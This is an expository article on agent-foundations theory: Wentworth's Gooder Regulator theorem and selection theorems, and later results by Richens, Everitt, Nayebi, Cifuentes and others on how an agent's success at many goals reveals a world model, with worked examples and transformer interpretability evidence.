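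Even the whole regulator encodes the posterior only as finely as its tasks require. In the example, its purchases show that the probability after c lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and that the probability after d is at least 0.7. To recover 0.6 and 0.8, one would need to see how it responds to prices at every level. (Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of this for agents that are not quite optimal.)

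One could also call m₁, m₂ and m₃ plans: buy at neither price, buy only at 0.5, and buy at both. The proof gives no reason to prefer "belief" to "plan", because under its conditions each posterior has its own best plan, so the labels match both. With a few prices, a plan is short, and the word "model" may seem too strong. With thousands of possible tasks, a list with an instruction for each would be very long, and a regulator might do better to store probabilities and calculate its answers. But that argument depends on how much computation each method takes, which the theorem doesn't consider.

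*Natural Abstraction* also relates Wentworth's result to an older theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision problem exactly when someone who has the first could imitate the second by discarding detail or adding noise. In Wentworth's setting, a summary with one label per posterior is as useful as any other for every task that depends on S, and no summary with fewer labels has this property.

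If a regulator has less memory than that, there may be no single summary that is best for all purposes. In the betting example, a regulator with room for only two labels should group c with d if the price is always 0.5, but with a and b if the price is always 0.7. We therefore have the least reason to expect different agents to store the same thing when their memory is too small for all the distinctions that matter.

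### What selection theorems are for

Later in 2021, Wentworth placed his result in a wider research programme. *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as a result about what sort of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, the training of a machine-learning system or competition for profit, will favour in a broad class of environments. Such a theorem can show, without describing the process itself, that agents with a certain structure do better than agents without it, which gives some reason to expect that selection will produce the structure.

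Wentworth counts both the 1970 theorem and his own repair, nicknamed the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, as examples. Another group is the coherence theorems, according to which an agent that never wastes resources through inconsistent choices acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are, needs such results because people often attribute goals and beliefs to systems in which nobody can locate them. Wentworth gave the bacterium *E. coli* as an example in an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). To find sugar, the bacterium keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tracks the trend with a molecule on its surface that carries more phosphate groups when sugar increases and fewer when it decreases. Biologists say that the bacterium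 keeps an internal model of its surroundings, but their equations describe only chemical reactions, and Wentworth wants a way to get from the equations to the model. His own theorem would not predict much of a model here, because the bacterium may need only a record of the recent trend if its only decision is whether to swim on or tumble.

Selection theorems are attractive for AI alignment because they might apply to systems that nobody has built yet, whatever their design. Wentworth expects that good enough ones would solve most of the hardest parts of the problem. That is a large hope, because the existing results still depend heavily on their assumptions, as he discovered when he applied the coherence theorems to financial markets. An ideal market does not behave like a single agent with a utility function, even though it offers no free money and the theorems seem to imply that it should.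 The rate at which traders exchange Apple shares for Google shares can depend on how wealth moved between them earlier, even if the market's total holdings are the same. The theorems rely on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on history.

Wentworth's storage theorem likewise reaches its structural conclusion by assuming some structure, namely that all information from X must pass through M. Given this assumption, it shows which distinctions M has to preserve, but not that a good regulator must have a separate memory.

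### Neural networks as the regulator

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit data. Wentworth and his readers worked out how the theorem might apply to one in the discussion of his post. The training data are X, the finished weights are M, a new input is Y, and the network's output is R. S is what the network is supposed to predict, and Z measures how accurate the prediction is. For an image classifier, the weights must preserve whatever information in the training pictures helps to label new ones. The argument depends on there being new pictures, because with a fixed list of questions the weights could just store the answers.

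One commenter was impressed that a mathematical argument could support the claim that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. The commenter urged Wentworth to publish the argument as a paper. Wentworth agreed with the outline but said that each application would need careful setup, because which parts of a network count as the regulator, the summary and the two inputs varies between architectures. He expected the theorem to fit most architectures in use.

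In Wentworth's formula, Y sets the task but carries no information about S. A new picture carries information about its own label, so S has to be something more general than that label, such as the relation between pictures and labels, which the network learns from X and applies to Y.

The same commenter noted that the fourth condition would hold only to a degree. No training set is varied enough that every difference between possible beliefs about the world changes the network's best output on some example, and even if one existed, training on all its examples would take a long time. We can expect the weights to increasingly preserve the information that has affected performance so far in training. A network trained on a narrow task could therefore perform very well but lack most of what we would want from a model of the world, like the regulator that is only ever given the price 0.5.

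The conditions about optimality and storage are idealizations too. Training does not usually find the best possible weights, and an imperfect network may treat situations alike when it should distinguish them. Ordinary training also does not force the weights to hold as little information as possible, so they may preserve incidental details of the training data that are unrelated to S. This extra information is less of a problem. It makes the model harder to find among the weights, but by the first half of the proof, an optimal network given sufficiently varied tasks would still have to preserve every distinction between posteriors.

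Wentworth did not plan to write the paper himself and described the theorem as a side project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model matches the system's internal structure as well as its input-output behaviour. The storage theorem does not answer that question, because it determines which observations M must distinguish but not how M represents them.

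## What success at many goals reveals about an agent's world model

Wentworth's theorem applies to a regulator that makes every decision optimally and passes everything it has seen through a separate memory. Newer research uses how often an agent succeeds at a range of tasks, which is easier to measure, to study what the agent must know about its environment to do that well. The agent may make mistakes and can have any internal design.

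Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt took this approach in 2024 with agents that must cope with changes to their environment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. A hidden condition determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability of that condition. As the experimenter raises it, a good agent switches treatments when both have the same expected benefit, so the probability at which it switches reveals what it implicitly assumes about their effects. Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a broad class of such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. Levine points out that a thermostat would fail this test because it cannot adapt if someone wires it to an air conditioner.

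In that theorem the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its score, so it never has to plan a chain of consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals, which can take many steps. They wanted to settle an old dispute about whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal representation of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, and that the world is its own best model. Many AI agents since then have been "model-free", meaning they learn what to do without explicitly learning to predict what will happen.

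In the set-up, an agent in state s takes action r, and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P[s′|s,r], or P for short. There are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. The agent chooses actions to achieve a given goal, which is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

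The agent does not have to be optimal. If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with regret δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n.

### How a choice reveals a probability

When the maintenance robot heads for the engineer, its choice shows that it is more likely to find her than to repair the machine. Richens and colleagues construct either-or goals in which such a choice depends on a single probability P.

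Suppose we want to know the probability P that action r in state s leads to s′. We give the agent a goal with two branches, and its first action commits it to one of them. If it starts with r₁, it must then take action r in state s ten times, with at most k of those tries leading to s′. If it starts with r₂, it must do the same with more than k tries leading to s′. The agent has no deadline and can always get back to s, so its best chance of success on each branch depends only on P and k. For P = 0.3, the chances are as follows.

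| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | r₂ |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | r₂ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | r₂ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | r₁ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | r₁ |

An optimal agent switches from r₂ to r₁ at k = 3, so someone who sees only these first actions can estimate P as 3/10. The estimate is rough, because any P from about 0.26 to 0.35 produces the same switch, but more tries make it more precise. Changing k is like changing the ticket price in the betting example, because each choice shows only whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

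A less competent agent may switch at the wrong place, but its regret limits how far off it can be. With a regret of 0.4, it can choose the worse branch only if that branch has at least 60% of the better one's chance of success. At k = 2 the ratio is 62%, so the agent might switch one step early, and we would estimate P as 0.2. At k = 1 and k = 3 the ratio is well below 60%, so the agent can't make any other mistake.

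The general proof works in the same way. The number of successes in N tries has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1−P)). If an agent with regret δ switches at k\*, the count must be at most k\* with probability at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), and at least k\* with at least the same probability. For δ = 0 both probabilities are at least one half, so k\* is the median. For larger δ, k\* can be further from the middle, but Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, keeps it within √(NP(1−P)/(1−δ)) of NP. Dividing by N gives the error of the estimate. Since N tries make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1, the result is

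|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

| P | Regret δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 201 | 0.158 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 201 | 0.010 |

Quadrupling the number of tries halves the error. The agent in the third row achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its choices still constrain P. At a depth of 1,801, they would constrain P as tightly as the second agent's choices do. In the last row, the possible error is as large as the probability itself, so a fairly good agent need not know that a one-in-a-hundred event can happen.

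The proof uses only the either-or goals, one for each k and each transition, so the agent can be bad at everything else. This makes the theorem stronger, but Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call this class of goals unnatural and note that succeeding at it is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. For example, few people would ask a robot to make a door jam at most three times in ten. A robot could be excellent at ordinary jobs but poor at these, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

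Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, partly answers this with simpler goals. The either-or goals above combine a huge number of sequences, one for each order in which successes and failures can occur. Cifuentes needs only two sequences at a time, such as "succeed four times in a row, or fail nine times in a row", and the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log n)/n. But the goals are still about how often one transition happens.

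### Immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that this is a fact about short-sighted agents rather than a weakness of their first proof. Even if an agent is optimal at every goal of the form "be in one of these states after your next action", no procedure can extract a bound on any transition probability from its policy.

This is because such an agent only has to rank its actions. If it picks r₁ to reach s′, then r₁ is at least as likely to lead there as any other action, but that likelihood could be 0.01 or 0.99. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value of P.

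The 1970 theorem also concerns a single step from state and action to outcome. Nayebi makes this connection explicitly, noting that constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps.

### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then gave each agent either-or goals, in a simplified version that compares a run of successes with a run of failures, and reconstructed the transition probabilities from its choices alone.

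Raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155 for the agents with the least experience, and from 0.066 to 0.031 for those with the most. Deeper goals helped much more with the experienced agents because an agent that has barely explored its environment has little knowledge to extract.

Every group of agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case regret was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked, and its average error fell roughly as one over the square root of n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04. This suggests that the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal is stricter than necessary.

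The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that one can recover an agent's model from its behaviour when the agent has one. It does not test whether model-free agents learn world models.

### In what sense the agent contains a model

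Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem supports this if "model" means information. Anyone who has the agent's policy for all the either-or goals can calculate the transition probabilities, so a training method that produces such a policy has in effect learned them. But a lookup table could satisfy the theorem without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. In the terms of the earlier sections, this is a behavioural claim, but it is much more demanding than Conant and Ashby's, since the recovered model can predict how the environment will develop under any series of actions.

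The recovered model also describes the true environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

Knowing every transition probability still leaves some causal questions unanswered. If two features of the environment always change in the same time step, the probabilities usually do not show which one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which is the cause, but if someone interferes with one of the features, the agent may need to know. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments, as in the 2024 theorem, requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

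The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and that its policy is deterministic. Several papers in 2026 tried to do without these assumptions.

### Average success, chance and hidden states

If an agent with a random policy tosses a coin between the two branches of every either-or goal, it achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about P. Cifuentes therefore extends the theorem to random policies only for regret below one half.

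Nayebi, who presents his results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense, also allows random policies and requires only that regret be low on average over the either-or goals, but his conclusion is weaker. In the 2025 theorem, deeper goals reduce the possible error to zero for any regret below 1. In Nayebi's bound, one part of the average error shrinks with depth, but another part is proportional to the average regret and remains. An agent with low average regret may still do badly on every goal that tests some small part of its environment, and deeper goals about that part would not help.

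When the agent cannot see the whole state, it has to rely on memory. Nayebi considers bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, so the agent can tell them apart only by using its stored summary M. Some event has probability 0.75 after the first history and 0.25 after the second. An agent that bets on the more likely outcome wins with probability 0.75 in both cases.

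Now suppose M is the same after both histories. The agent then bets on the event with the same probability q, and so bets wrongly with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. A wrong bet wins a quarter of the time, two thirds less often than the best bet. The regrets are therefore (1 − q) × 2/3 and q × 2/3, which average 1/3 for any q. If the agent merges such histories, giving both the same M, in 30% of the tested cases, its average regret is at least 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. In general, if the event's probability is at least γ above one half after one history and at least γ below it after the other, the average regret is at least the share of cases merged times 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

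This quantifies the regret an agent incurs for each distinction its memory fails to preserve, whereas Wentworth's theorem required the agent to preserve all of them. Like Wentworth, Nayebi assumes that the past affects the agent's decisions only through M. He also proves a version of the other half of Wentworth's result. If two agents' regret on the same tests approaches zero and neither stores more than the tests require, their memories preserve the same distinctions and differ only in their labels.

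### Why yes-or-no bets are not enough

As in the betting example, a memory that supports the right bets need not contain the right probabilities. Nayebi proves this for yes-or-no bets with an environment that has two hidden states. The agent will observe 0 forever if the environment starts in the first state and 1 forever if it starts in the second. Suppose the first state has a probability of 0.6. Any event the agent could bet on includes the run of zeros, the run of ones, both or neither, so its probability is 0.6, 0.4, 1 or 0. The best policy is to bet on any event that includes the zeros and against any that does not. This policy would still be best if the first state had a probability of 0.9, so no number of yes-or-no bets can distinguish the two cases, even if the agent bets perfectly.

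Nayebi estimates the event's probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. He repeats the offer with K evenly spaced chances, and the share of offers in which the agent prefers the event is the estimate. Its mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, it could be as high as 0.15, so the method needs agents that are very good at these choices.

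Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities are recoverable even if every state looks the same to the agent, because his goals refer to the hidden states themselves. The agent can achieve such a goal by moving at random, without ever finding out that it has done so, and only has to get the first choice between branches right. The theorem does not explain how an agent could learn to make that choice when it can't see the results. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which every state looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

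In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. They prove that an agent's memory must distinguish two environments whenever success in them depends on taking different actions in the same state.

### How much information a policy carries

Most agents are not good at every goal, but an optimal policy for a single goal also reveals something about the environment. Harwood and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a reward depending on the state, and an observer who at first considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. If the observer learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal, she gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. This follows by symmetry,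 because there are mⁿ such policies, and swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is, so each is best in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, she gains about 46 bits about an environment that takes 1,900 separate probabilities to describe. By this measure, a policy that always takes the same action is as informative as any other. The information is what an observer can infer from knowing that the policy is optimal, so even an object that does only one thing, such as a doorstop, can supply it. Ruffini measures the information shared by the regulator and its world using the lengths of the shortest programs that describe them, and shows that if regulation makes the world's output Δ bits more compressible, each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ roughly halves the upper limit on the probability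 of that pair.

### Evidence from inside neural networks

These theorems don't describe the agent's internal workings, but researchers can examine those directly in neural networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by random processes with a few hidden states. Because they knew each process exactly, they could calculate the posterior over its hidden states after any sequence. They found a linear function that closely mapped the network's internal activity to that posterior. With three hidden states, the posteriors form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the same pattern appeared in the network's activity. The networks also preserved distinctions that matter only for symbols further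 ahead, although they were trained only to predict the next one. The match with the posterior goes beyond Wentworth's theorem, which would allow arbitrary labels in place of the probabilities. But a function fitted to a network may do part of the computation itself, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can then be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the fitted function or in the two together. Researchers usually check this by altering the activity and seeing whether the network behaves as if the world had changed.
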